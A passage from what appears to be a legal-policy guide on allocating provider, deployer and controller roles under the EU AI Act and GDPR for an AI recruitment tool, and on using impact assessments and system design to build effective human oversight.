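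The agreement is harder to arrange further up the supply chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes providers who reach a general-purpose model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. An AI system may also call an outside search service while running, and the operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. The exemption in Article 25(4) does not help much, because it covers free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, and a free web service is seldom open source. Schnurr leaves open whether such services fall under the duty.

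Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a regulation think tank, with support or input from members that include Apple and Microsoft. He warns that suppliers may withdraw useful components if the duty to share information is too broad or too uncertain. Companies that sell general-purpose components would benefit from a narrow duty, but the duty is in fact uncertain. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the AI Act, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

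### A product licensed under the supplier's name

The roles are clearest when the consultancy licenses a finished product under its own name. It is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The retailer can lose this simpler position, however. Article 25(1) makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider if they do one of three things to a system that is already on the market or in service:

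- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The retailer might ask for its own logo on the tool so that it matches the rest of the staff website. Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* (2026) warns that this can make the retailer the provider, even if the original company does all the rebranding. A provider that fails to meet its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

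Lawyers disagree about whether a contract can shift liability away from the company whose name is on the tool. The rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". Mishcon de Reya nevertheless say that the company remains liable under the Act, whatever the contract's terms. Slaughter and May treat a contractual allocation as an exception to the rule, but ask what it would look like in practice.

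The wording supports Slaughter and May's reading. Companies can always agree privately about who does the work and who pays, so the phrase would add nothing if it didn't affect their duties under the Act. But an authority that finds the retailer's logo on a defective tool cannot see the contract and will probably approach the retailer first. The retailer should leave the supplier's name in place unless it has a good reason to use its own logo.

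Substantial modification covers certain changes not foreseen in the original conformity assessment, the compliance check before release. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that extends an applicant-screening tool to internal promotions and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. The retailer's human resources department could make such a change without the supplier knowing, and Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act to tell the supplier.

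### A general-purpose model configured for hiring

The change of purpose matters most for general-purpose AI. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a high-risk purpose, even though it has not altered the system technically.

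The provider is the consultancy if it builds this tool and sells it under its own name, but the retailer if the consultancy builds it for the retailer to use under the retailer's name. The provider is less clear when the consultancy only writes the prompts inside the retailer's existing account. Article 25 has no test for cases in which one party orders the change and another makes it. The retailer seems the more likely provider, since Article 3(3) treats a party that has a system developed the same as one that develops it, but the consultancy is also a "third party" that could fall under Article 25.

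Many employers will never build a tool. Schnurr describes human resources staff who still rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and, in some cases, to compare candidates' skills and degrees. He finds it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider. Slaughter and May are also unsure whether simply using a system for a new high-risk purpose makes the user a provider. CDBF think it can, and give the example of a bank that asks a general chatbot to rate a customer's credit.

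The argument against CDBF's view is that Article 25 refers to modifying the intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends. A recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot may be misusing it, but she has not changed the use its provider intended. Schnurr also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

A high threshold has a worse consequence, though, because nobody would owe the applicants any oversight under the AI Act, even though the chatbot was ranking them. The chatbot's maker never designed it for hiring, and the retailer would be using a system that is not officially high-risk. This is a good reason to treat the retailer as the provider when it instructs or knowingly allows its staff to rank applicants with the chatbot. The case is weaker if one recruiter does so against company policy.

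The answer can also depend on how the chatbot is marketed. The change-of-purpose rule applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. In the European Commission's draft view, a chatbot is already high-risk if its maker does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The maker would then be the provider from the start, and the retailer could remain a deployer as long as it did not rebrand or substantially modify the chatbot. The retailer should therefore read the maker's terms and sales material before anyone writes a prompt.

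### What the first provider still owes

When someone else becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the first provider loses that role for the system in question, but under Article 25(2) it must cooperate closely with the new provider. The amendments of July 2026 specify that, where relevant, the first provider must hand over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The known failure modes are especially useful for oversight because recruiters can then look for those errors.

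The duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that the AI Act does not specify where this restriction must appear or whether the provider must also enforce it technically. A usage policy that permits hiring decisions as long as a person reviews them would hardly qualify, since it allows a high-risk use.

It is also unclear whether the restriction helps a company whose system becomes a component of a hiring tool. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement with component suppliers and has no matching exception. DATUREX's *Recital 85*, which reproduces another passage of the preamble, supports a wide duty for makers of general-purpose systems to cooperate closely with the providers of high-risk systems. But this duty applies "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation", so a supplier could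 argue that the exception in Article 25(2) provides otherwise. A consultancy that builds a recruitment tool on a system whose maker forbids that use should not expect the maker's help.

Lawmakers have also negotiated over the penalty for refusing to cooperate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted to make breaches punishable and extend the duties to providers of general-purpose models. Article 25(4) now expressly includes AI models. The original Article 99 had no specific EU-level fine for breaches of Article 25, so anyone who wants to rely on a penalty should check the final list there.

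Official guidance could settle several of these disputes. In December 2025 the Commission promised to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, as MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported. They were still in preparation according to the draft guidelines on classification published in May 2026, and there was no sign of them by early December. Until they appear, a supplier and a client that disagree about their roles should write down the facts and reasons behind each reading and make sure that one of them does the provider's work.

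### A managed service

In a managed service, the retailer forwards its applications to the consultancy, which runs its own tool, has its own staff review the results and sends back a shortlist. The consultancy is normally the provider, since it developed the tool and put it into service under its own name. The deployer is harder to identify.

The European Commission says in its transparency guidelines that an organisation remains the deployer if contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. But a company that commissions an advertising agency is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. Jones Walker infer that a brand is probably a deployer if it selects the tools, sets the parameters or directs their use.

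By analogy, a retailer that sets the selection criteria and the cut-off score is the deployer even if none of its employees opens the tool. A retailer is probably not the deployer if it asks a recruitment agency for five good candidates and neither knows nor decides how the agency finds them. The agency would be the deployer, and also the provider if the tool is its own. The comparison with advertising is imperfect, because an advertiser receives a finished advertisement whereas the retailer may receive scores and act on them. The Commission treats responsibility for outputs as part of authority, so a retailer that relies on the scores should assume it is a deployer. The AI Act does not limit a system to one deployer, so the consultancy may be one too.

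Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent overseers but does not require them to be its employees. The retailer can therefore assign the consultancy's reviewers, provided they have the necessary training and authority. The reviewers need to know what the shop job demands and be able to move an applicant from "reject" to "shortlist" without asking the sales team.

The reviewers also have a conflict of interest. Each override is evidence that their employer's product made a mistake, and if the retailer pays a fixed price per application, careful reading reduces the consultancy's profit. Baum and Laux suggest a more independent overseer at another level, which fits this case well. One of the retailer's own recruiters could assess a sample of applications before seeing the consultancy's decisions, and the retailer should keep the power to suspend the service.

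### Controller and processor

The roles in the GDPR do not match those in the AI Act. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines, a processor may choose technical details such as the software, but the controller must make the essential choices, including whose data to use, which data, and for how long.

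The retailer is normally the controller for its own recruitment in all five arrangements. The consultancy's role depends on what it does with the applications:

- It has no role if it only gives advice, or installs software on the retailer's computers, and never handles applicants' data.
- It is a processor if it trains a model on past applications, hosts the tool or reviews applications, and does so on the retailer's instructions.
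- It is a controller for any purpose of its own, such as using the retailer's applications to improve a product for other clients.
- It is a joint controller if it and the retailer together decide why and how to process the applications.

One company can have very different roles under the AI Act and the GDPR. A consultancy that licenses and hosts a ranking tool is the provider under the AI Act, with extensive duties of its own, but may be only a processor under the GDPR. A retailer that commissions a tool under its own name is the provider, deployer and controller at once.

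The controller must also provide the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees for certain automated decisions. A rejected applicant can require the retailer to have a person reconsider the result, even if the reviewers work for the consultancy. The retailer may let those reviewers handle the request only if it gives them the power to change the result.

### SCHUFA: when the supplier's score is the decision

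In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected the credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it supplied information and its clients made the decisions (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

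The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. On that basis, the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision wherever the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency, which could, would owe the applicant nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

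The Court's reasoning is not specific to lending, so it could well apply to a score for job applicants. But SCHUFA was a controller that ran its own scoring business for many lenders. A consultancy that keeps its own database of candidates and sells scores to several retailers is in a similar position. It may need its own legal ground for automated decisions and may have to offer applicants human intervention itself. If the consultancy scores one retailer's applications strictly on that retailer's instructions, the automated decision is more likely to be the retailer's, although the Court did not consider that situation.

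The judgment also makes the supplier's legal position depend on how each client uses the product. Suppose two retailers buy identical scores. One has recruiters who read every application and often invite people with low scores, while the other rejects the lowest half unread. Only the second clearly draws strongly on the score. Calling the product "decision support" in the contract will not protect the supplier. The supplier should ask each client how many low-scoring applicants its recruiters invited last month. If the answer is none out of several thousand, the supplier should assume that its score determines who is rejected.

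Trade secrecy does not fully excuse a controller from explaining a decision to applicants either. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data. If the controller believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A retailer that is the controller therefore needs a supplier who will explain the score, because the supplier's refusal would not be a lawful reason for failing to tell an applicant why the tool rejected her.

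## How impact assessment decides what oversight is needed

An impact assessment is a documented study of how a system may affect people, which an organisation makes before using the system and updates later. For oversight, the assessment should specify which outputs a person must check, how soon, and with what power to change them. For example, "A recruiter reads every proposed rejection that involves a career break before the email goes out, and can shortlist the applicant without asking anyone" is precise enough for the consultancy to build and the retailer to staff. "Recruiters will review the results" is too vague because it leaves out all three details.

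The first version of an assessment consists largely of predictions about what will go wrong and who will notice. Once the tool is running, the retailer can compare them with its records of overrides and complaints, and change the oversight where the predictions were wrong.

### The procedure

Methods divide the work differently, but most contain the following steps, shown here for the retailer's ranking tool:

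1. Describe the use. The tool scores 500 applications a day for shop jobs. The description should follow what people really do, so if recruiters open only the shortlist, it should state that nobody reads the rejections.
2. List the users and the people affected. These include the recruiters, the store managers and the applicants, and also groups of applicants who might do worse than others, such as parents returning to work or people with foreign qualifications.
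3. Identify the harms to each group. Some come from wrong outputs and some from misuse of correct ones, as when a manager uses a score for cashier work to fill a warehouse job.
4. Rate how likely and how severe each harm would be without any safeguards.
5. Choose measures. If the parser misreads two-column CVs, the consultancy can repair it, or the retailer can ask applicants to fill in a form. Oversight is for the harms that remain after such repairs.
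6. Judge the remaining risk, on the assumption that people will miss some of the errors.
7. Decide whether to proceed. The decision needs a named person who is free to refuse.
8. Review the assessment on a fixed date, and earlier if the tool, the jobs or the applicants change.

The law firm Freshfields gives human oversight as an example of a mitigation measure, which belongs at step 5. Many projects start at that step instead. The client promises "a human in the loop" in the project plan, and somebody later writes an assessment that gives this promise as the mitigation for every risk. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says the assessment should inform the decision to deploy, not justify it afterwards. The retailer should therefore finish a first version before it commits to buying the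 tool, because refusing becomes much harder after it has paid and announced a launch date.

### Rating likelihood and severity

Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a method for step 4. He prepared the document for the European Commission's research department to help scientists applying for EU funding, and it carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains the method. The assessor takes each fundamental right separately and rates the risk to it as low, medium, high or very high, based on likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach. Severity depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right.

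The method has no numerical scores, and the assessor doesn't average the risk ratings for different rights. Suppose the tool poses a low risk to applicants' privacy, because recruiters see the same CVs as before, but a high risk of discrimination, because it learned from managers who avoided people with career breaks. Averaging the two would give "medium" and hide the high risk of discrimination.

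Ratings in words also have a weakness, because two assessors can both write "medium" and mean different things. The retailer should record the estimate behind each rating. If the parser misreads only 2% of CVs, or ten a day, the errors still affect 2,500 people over 250 working days. The consultancy can often test the tool instead of guessing, by running it on last year's applications and comparing the results with the recruiters' decisions, although those decisions may contain the same bias.

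Testing for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, which the GDPR normally restricts. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended a permission to deployers of high-risk systems, who may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. But many employers never collect this data. Comparing women with men is easier because sex is not one of the GDPR's special categories of data.

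### From harm to oversight measure

The table takes three harms through to a measure. The ratings are illustrative, and another retailer might reach different ones.

| Harm | Likelihood / severity | What a person does, and when | Authority | Record that tests the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parser misreads an unusual CV layout, and the tool rejects a qualified applicant | Medium / medium | A recruiter reads the original CV before the rejection goes out | The recruiter can shortlist the applicant alone | Parsing errors in a random sample of other CVs |
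| The model marks down career breaks, so it rejects more women | High / high | A recruiter reads each proposed rejection that involves a break, and an analyst compares women's and men's results every week | The recruiter can shortlist the applicant, and the head of recruitment can switch off the score the same day | Overrides that mention career breaks, and the weekly comparison |
| An applicant reports a mistake, but the job has already gone | Medium / high | A second recruiter reviews the case within two working days, while one interview slot stays open | The second recruiter can give the applicant that slot | Complaints upheld, and how long each took |

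All three rows concern rejections. A wrong "shortlist" wastes an interview and may displace a better applicant, but a recruiter will probably notice the mistake at the interview. A wrong "reject" usually goes unnoticed because the recruiter never meets the applicant. The retailer should therefore spend most of its review time on rejections, even though recruiters find the shortlist more interesting.

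The deadline for a review depends on when the harm becomes hard to undo. For a rejected applicant, this is when the retailer fills the last vacancy, which may be weeks away for a management job but only two days for Christmas staff. The authority reviewers need depends on what would stop the harm. A recruiter can correct a single application, but if the model undervalues a whole group, someone must be able to suspend use of the score.

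Random sampling would be a poor substitute for the check in the first row. Suppose ten of the day's 500 CVs have a layout that the parser is known to misread. A recruiter who reads 25 applications at random will miss all of them on about six days out of ten. Reading those ten CVs instead, at five minutes each, takes 50 minutes. The retailer still needs some random checks, because they can reveal other misread layouts that nobody anticipated.

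### When oversight cannot make the system acceptable

Oversight lowers a risk only if the overseer can recognise a wrong output and correct it in time. The assessment should reject the system, or at least the proposed use, if any of the following remains true after the consultancy has changed the design:

- The law bans the practice, such as inferring applicants' emotions from a video interview.
- Nobody can tell when an output is wrong. Suppose the tool predicts how long each applicant would stay in the job. A recruiter cannot check this from a CV, and rejected applicants never get the chance to prove the prediction wrong.
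- The harm comes before anyone can act. If a fraud detector stops a welfare payment at once, a review next week may come after the rent was due.
- Adequate review would take more time than the client will pay for.
- The error affects a whole group, and nobody involved is able or willing to correct the model.

In other cases, the retailer has to estimate how much harm will remain. If the tool wrongly rejects 20 good applicants a day and recruiters catch half of these mistakes, ten good applicants a day are still rejected. The share caught should be measured in a test, because people usually overestimate how many mistakes reviewers catch.

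An assessment should always compare the tool with the present process, because ten wrong rejections a day may still be fewer than the retailer makes without it, which is a fair argument for using it. The assessment should also consider whether the same people are wrongly rejected each time. Five recruiters will overlook different applicants, so someone rejected by one may impress another next month. A single model will probably treat the same applicant the same way every time. If many shops use that model, it could keep a wrongly rejected applicant out of most local jobs, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

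A refusal can also be partial. The retailer might drop the "reject" label and use the score only to decide which applications recruiters read first. This works if they eventually read all of them, but if they always stop after the first hundred, the low-ranked applicants are no better off.

### The retailer needs a DPIA, and a public employment service also needs a FRIA

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 gives the example of a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this example also covers decisions that aren't "solely" automated, so the retailer probably needs a DPIA even if a recruiter reads every application. Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA*, an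 Italian commentary, finds that systems which evaluate people with innovative technology nearly always need one.

A DPIA must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out the measures to address them. The controller, here the retailer, must complete it before the processing begins. Training a model on old applications is also processing, so the retailer should assess that stage before handing the files to the consultancy. If the DPIA shows that a high risk will remain despite the measures, the retailer must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

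The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but only for some deployers. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, in the version of July 2026, three groups must carry one out:

- bodies governed by public law, and
- private organisations that provide public services, if either of these uses a high-risk system from the Annex III list, except in critical infrastructure
- any deployer that uses AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance

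A clothing or grocery chain that ranks job applicants is in none of these groups. It would need a FRIA if it offered store credit and used AI to score the customers who applied. A public employment service that uses the same ranking tool to match jobseekers with vacancies needs both assessments. The harms from the service's use of the tool may also be more severe, because a jobseeker can apply to another shop but usually cannot choose another employment service.

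The two assessments overlap, but Cyber Security 360 point out that a FRIA is not simply a DPIA for AI, because it may be required even when the system processes no personal data. They also warn that different departments can describe the same system several times, in different words and on different dates. They recommend describing the processing once and using that description for every assessment. A shared description also helps oversight, because the data protection officer and the head of recruitment may otherwise have different ideas of who reads the rejections.

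### What Article 27 requires about oversight

A FRIA has six parts. For the employment service, they would contain the following:

- the process in which the service uses the tool, from a jobseeker's registration to an employer's interview
- how long and how often it will use the tool
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the information that the provider supplied
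- how the service implements human oversight, "according to the instructions for use"
- what it will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure

The oversight part of the assessment is only a description, so an employment service could write "a caseworker reviews each ranking" and appear to have completed it. The description becomes useful when it explains, for each risk identified, which caseworker acts, with what information, by when and with what authority. It also depends heavily on the provider. If the instructions for use tell the caseworker only to "exercise judgement", the employment service has little to implement and should go back to the provider before it starts.

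The AI Office has drafted a standard questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), so oversight is one of its six parts. An explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out and how their duty relates to the provider's. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, which could show whether the answers distinguish real oversight from a formality. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will follow.

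When the duty takes effect in December 2027, the deployer must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority. In Germany, this will often be the Federal Network Agency, which Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes as the central supervisory and complaints authority for the AI Act. Notifying the authority does not mean it has approved the system, and Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for an answer.

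In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment that the provider has already made. Article 27 does not define "similar". Two offices of one employment service would probably count if they use the same version of the tool for the same kinds of job and with the same staffing. If one office has a caseworker for every 50 jobseekers and the other has one for every 400, the description of the harms may apply to both, but the oversight part will not.

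### Can a DPIA do the work of a FRIA?

The original Article 27 treated the FRIA as a complement to any existing DPIA. The amended version lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA, or copy them into the FRIA, where they already meet one of the article's obligations. Digital rights groups disagree about how much this matters. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that it could become a shortcut that narrows FRIAs to data protection risks. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* accepts cross-references, which ECNL had recommended, because the deployer must still assess the effect on fundamental rights. But ECNL would not accept a DPIA as a replacement, since DPIAs are not published and in practice do not cover all fundamental rights.

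A DPIA should already consider rights other than data protection, but according to Rijo, Mantelero finds that in practice it usually gives them little attention. Assessors justify their conclusions in data protection terms, which obscures the effect on other rights.

Cross-references seem harmless for facts, such as what the tool does and how often, but they are riskier for harms. In a typical DPIA, the retailer might conclude that it stores CVs securely, deletes them after six months and tells applicants about the scoring. All of that could be true even if the tool rejects nearly everyone with a career break. Since the retailer will not write a FRIA, its DPIA is probably the only place where the law requires it to consider this harm. The GDPR's reference to "rights and freedoms" is broad enough to include it.

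A retailer can also use a FRIA method voluntarily. ECNL wrote its guide mainly for public authorities, but other organisations can follow it. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

### Canada's impact levels and ISO/IEC 42005

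Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets a fixed amount of human involvement for each level of risk, which neither EU assessment does. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision in whole or in part. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives organisations of any kind guidance on AI impact assessments.

| Assessment | Who must do it | What it settles about oversight | What follows |
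|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Controllers whose processing is likely to create a high risk | Nothing fixed; oversight is one possible measure | Consulting the authority if a high risk remains |
| FRIA | The deployers named in Article 27 | The deployer describes how it implements oversight | Notifying the market surveillance authority |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | The impact level determines whether a person must make the final decision | Publishing the result |
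| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The organisation chooses its own measures | Keeping the record and reviewing it |

The Canadian questionnaire scores each answer about risk, adding points, for example, if a decision's effects are hard to reverse. The total score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. A score of up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and above 75% is level IV.

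Other questions concern safeguards, such as consultation and testing. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 55% is at level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction brings it below 50%, to level II, which has no such requirement. The rule rewards precautions, but it also means that thorough precautions of other kinds can remove the requirement for a person to decide. This makes sense if the safeguards reduce the harm, but is harder to defend if the department mainly has good paperwork.

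The Canadian method is quick and easy to enforce, and it prevents a department from claiming that a severe system needs only light supervision. But it adds different harms together, which Mantelero's method avoids. It also assigns one level to the whole system, whereas the retailer needs stricter checks on rejections than on shortlists.

ISO/IEC 42005 leaves more to the organisation. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, how to record foreseeable benefits, harms and misuse, and how to connect the result with other assessments. It fits well with the management system in ISO/IEC 42001, but it provides guidance rather than certification requirements. A supplier that claims to "follow ISO/IEC 42005" should therefore be able to show the client its assessment.

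### Consulting applicants and overseers

A consultancy and a retailer can easily overlook a harm that an applicant would recognise at once. The GDPR requires a controller to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". A recital of the AI Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society in a FRIA, and *Proposing PaFRIA* builds an assessment process around such participation. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) also wants assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or to seek help from people who do. It regards prevention as the main purpose of a FRIA, which implies that consultation must come early enough to change the design.

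The retailer cannot consult next year's applicants because nobody knows who they are, but it can pay a few recent applicants for an hour of their time and approach a job centre, a disability organisation and a group for parents returning to work. Its own shop staff are easier to reach, but they all got through the old selection process and may not know why others failed. The people it consults should therefore include applicants it rejected.

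It is better to show people a rejection email and ask what they would do next than to ask what they think of AI in recruitment, which will produce opinions that nobody can use in a design. If most would not realise they could ask for a review, the complaints procedure is unlikely to reveal the tool's mistakes, and the retailer will need more checks before the rejections go out. The assessment should record what people said and what changed as a result, or why nothing changed.

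The overseers are stakeholders too, because the system changes their work:

- Their workload may rise. If a recruiter must write a reason for every override but can approve a recommendation with one click, she has an incentive to approve.
- They may lose skill. A recruiter who sees only scored and sorted applications for two years gets less practice in judging an application for herself. The retailer could give her a regular batch without scores, which would also provide independent decisions to compare with the tool's.
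- They may take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A recruiter may have to answer for a rejection that she had less than a minute to consider. The retailer should record how much time and information its recruiters had, so that anyone investigating a mistake can see the conditions in which they worked.

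Recruiters will speak more freely if their manager is not in the room. They should see a working version of the tool before the retailer decides how to oversee it, because they can often tell from a few examples which checks they would skip on a busy day.

### What a supplier can assess without the client

A consultancy that sells a finished product has to start its assessment before it knows who will buy it. As the provider of a high-risk system, it must still manage the product's foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It can test which layouts the parser misreads, how adding a career break to an otherwise identical CV changes its score, and how the tool behaves when part of an application is missing.

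The consultancy cannot find out on its own who will apply to this retailer or how its recruiters will work, and it cannot judge how severe a rejection is for people in a town with only one large employer. It should therefore turn its assumptions about these matters into conditions of use. For example, it might write that the remaining risk is acceptable only if a recruiter reads every proposed rejection for at least three minutes. The retailer can then compare this condition with its staffing. At 400 rejections a day, the reading would take 20 hours, so a retailer with two recruiters would know before launch that it could not comply.

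The consultancy often drafts the client's assessment as well, because it understands the tool and has done assessments before. This saves time, but the consultancy loses a sale or a project if the conclusion is "do not proceed". Somebody at the retailer who isn't responsible for the project's budget should therefore check the ratings and make the final decision. For a DPIA, the retailer must seek the advice of its data protection officer if it has one, and it remains responsible for the assessment whoever writes it.

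### Checking the assumptions after launch

Article 27 requires the deployer to update a FRIA when it considers that any of the six parts has changed or is out of date. The GDPR similarly requires a review of a DPIA, at least when the risk changes. Neither law specifies which records the organisation should check, so the assessment should list them in advance. The last column of the table of harms is a starting point for that list.

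Suppose the retailer rated the parser error as "medium" because it expected ten cases a day. In the first month, recruiters correct 30 a day, mostly from a new CV template on a popular job site. The consultancy should repair the parser rather than leave recruiters to keep correcting the same mistake. Until it does, the retailer needs another 100 minutes of reading time a day.

Low numbers of overrides or complaints are harder to interpret. If recruiters override only one recommendation in 200, the tool may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking its recommendations. Decisions recruiters make without seeing the scores can help the retailer tell which is true. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence that the tool works well, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and may not know that a tool was involved.

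The retailer should also decide before launch which findings will lead to action. For example, it could agree that the head of recruitment will suspend the score if women's shortlisting rate stays more than five percentage points below men's for two weeks and nobody can explain the gap. The exact figure is debatable, and small numbers of applicants will sometimes produce a gap by chance. But a threshold agreed in advance is much harder to dismiss in December, when the shops need staff and nobody wants to switch the tool off.

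## Building oversight into the system

An impact assessment may conclude that a recruiter must read the application of every candidate with a career break whom the tool proposes to reject. She can do so only if the tool finds those applications, holds back the rejection emails and shows her the CVs. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

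### A sound system comes first

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, states in its second paragraph that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These risks may arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Oversight is meant especially for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A consultancy therefore can't deliver an inaccurate tool and rely on recruiters to correct its errors.

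Watson for Oncology shows why oversight should be built into a system. IBM designed it to recommend cancer treatments based on patients' records. The EDPS reports that it sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients. IBM relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. According to the EDPS, this delayed some treatments and led to others that were potentially harmful. But the evidence of harm is disputed. When the health news site STAT reported on IBM's internal documents in 2018, the hospital that had helped train Watson said it understood that the best-known unsafe recommendation came from a system test, not a real patient's care.

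Even with more time, the oncologists would have had difficulty catching these errors. Most doctors see few rare cancers, so the oncologists probably had the least experience with the cases where Watson was least reliable.

The retailer gains more from a better tool than from adding reviewers to the same tool. If the tool makes 20 wrong rejections a day and recruiters catch half, they miss ten. If the consultancy repairs the parser and removes 12 of those errors, eight remain, and recruiters who still catch half will miss four.

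### Measures for the provider and measures for the client

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must identify all of these measures before delivery, and a statement that the client will arrange appropriate supervision is too vague to meet this requirement.

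The same check can often be either an instruction to staff or a feature of the tool. The retailer might instruct recruiters to read certain CVs before a rejection goes out, or the tool might refuse to send the email until someone has opened the CV and recorded a decision. The built-in check still applies when recruiters are busy or new. But it can't make anyone read carefully, and the consultancy can't build in staff hours or the authority to overrule a score.

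The consultancy should also restrict access to any setting that could undo a built-in oversight measure. If every manager can replace mandatory approval with a rule that decisions take effect unless vetoed by six o'clock, managers may drop the approval step at the first backlog. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technology association VDE, notes that the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. The consultancy therefore needs a record of how it tested them.

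### Five abilities and how to test them

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the ranking tool, they could become the following functions and tests:

| Ability | Function in the tool | Test before handover |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and monitor it | A list of known weak spots, and a daily chart of scores, rejections and parsing failures | Feed in a day's old applications, 50 of them with damaged CVs. A recruiter should notice the problem and find its cause. |
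| Stay aware of automation bias | The CV appears before the recommendation, and a practice mode contains planted errors | Plant 20 wrong recommendations among 100, and count how many the recruiters correct. |
| Interpret the output | Each score comes with its meaning, its limits and the CV passages behind it | Ask recruiters what a score of 62 means. "A 62% chance of doing the job well" is wrong unless the consultancy has shown that. |
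| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A recruiter can decide without the score, change a recommendation or withdraw a rejection | Override ten recommendations and rerun the tool overnight. All ten changes should survive and reach the email system. |
| Intervene or stop the system | One control pauses rejection emails, and another switches off the tool | Press stop in the middle of a batch. No rejection should leave afterwards, and recruiters should be able to continue by hand. |

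The consultancy and the retailer should agree on pass marks in advance and run the tests with recruiters who did not help design the tool.

A tool that offers only an override button may fail the fourth test. A recruiter disregards an output when she sets the score aside and judges the application herself. She overrides it when she changes "reject" to "shortlist" before the rejection email goes out. Reversing a rejection she has already sent requires another email and, if interviews have started, a free interview slot.

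The practice mode follows a recommendation from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), which calls it a "forced error mode". The provider builds the function, and the deployer uses it for testing and training. AESIA wants it restricted to test environments because a planted error in live use could become a real one. Recruiters who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so their results may be better than in their everyday work.

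### Two people for biometric identification

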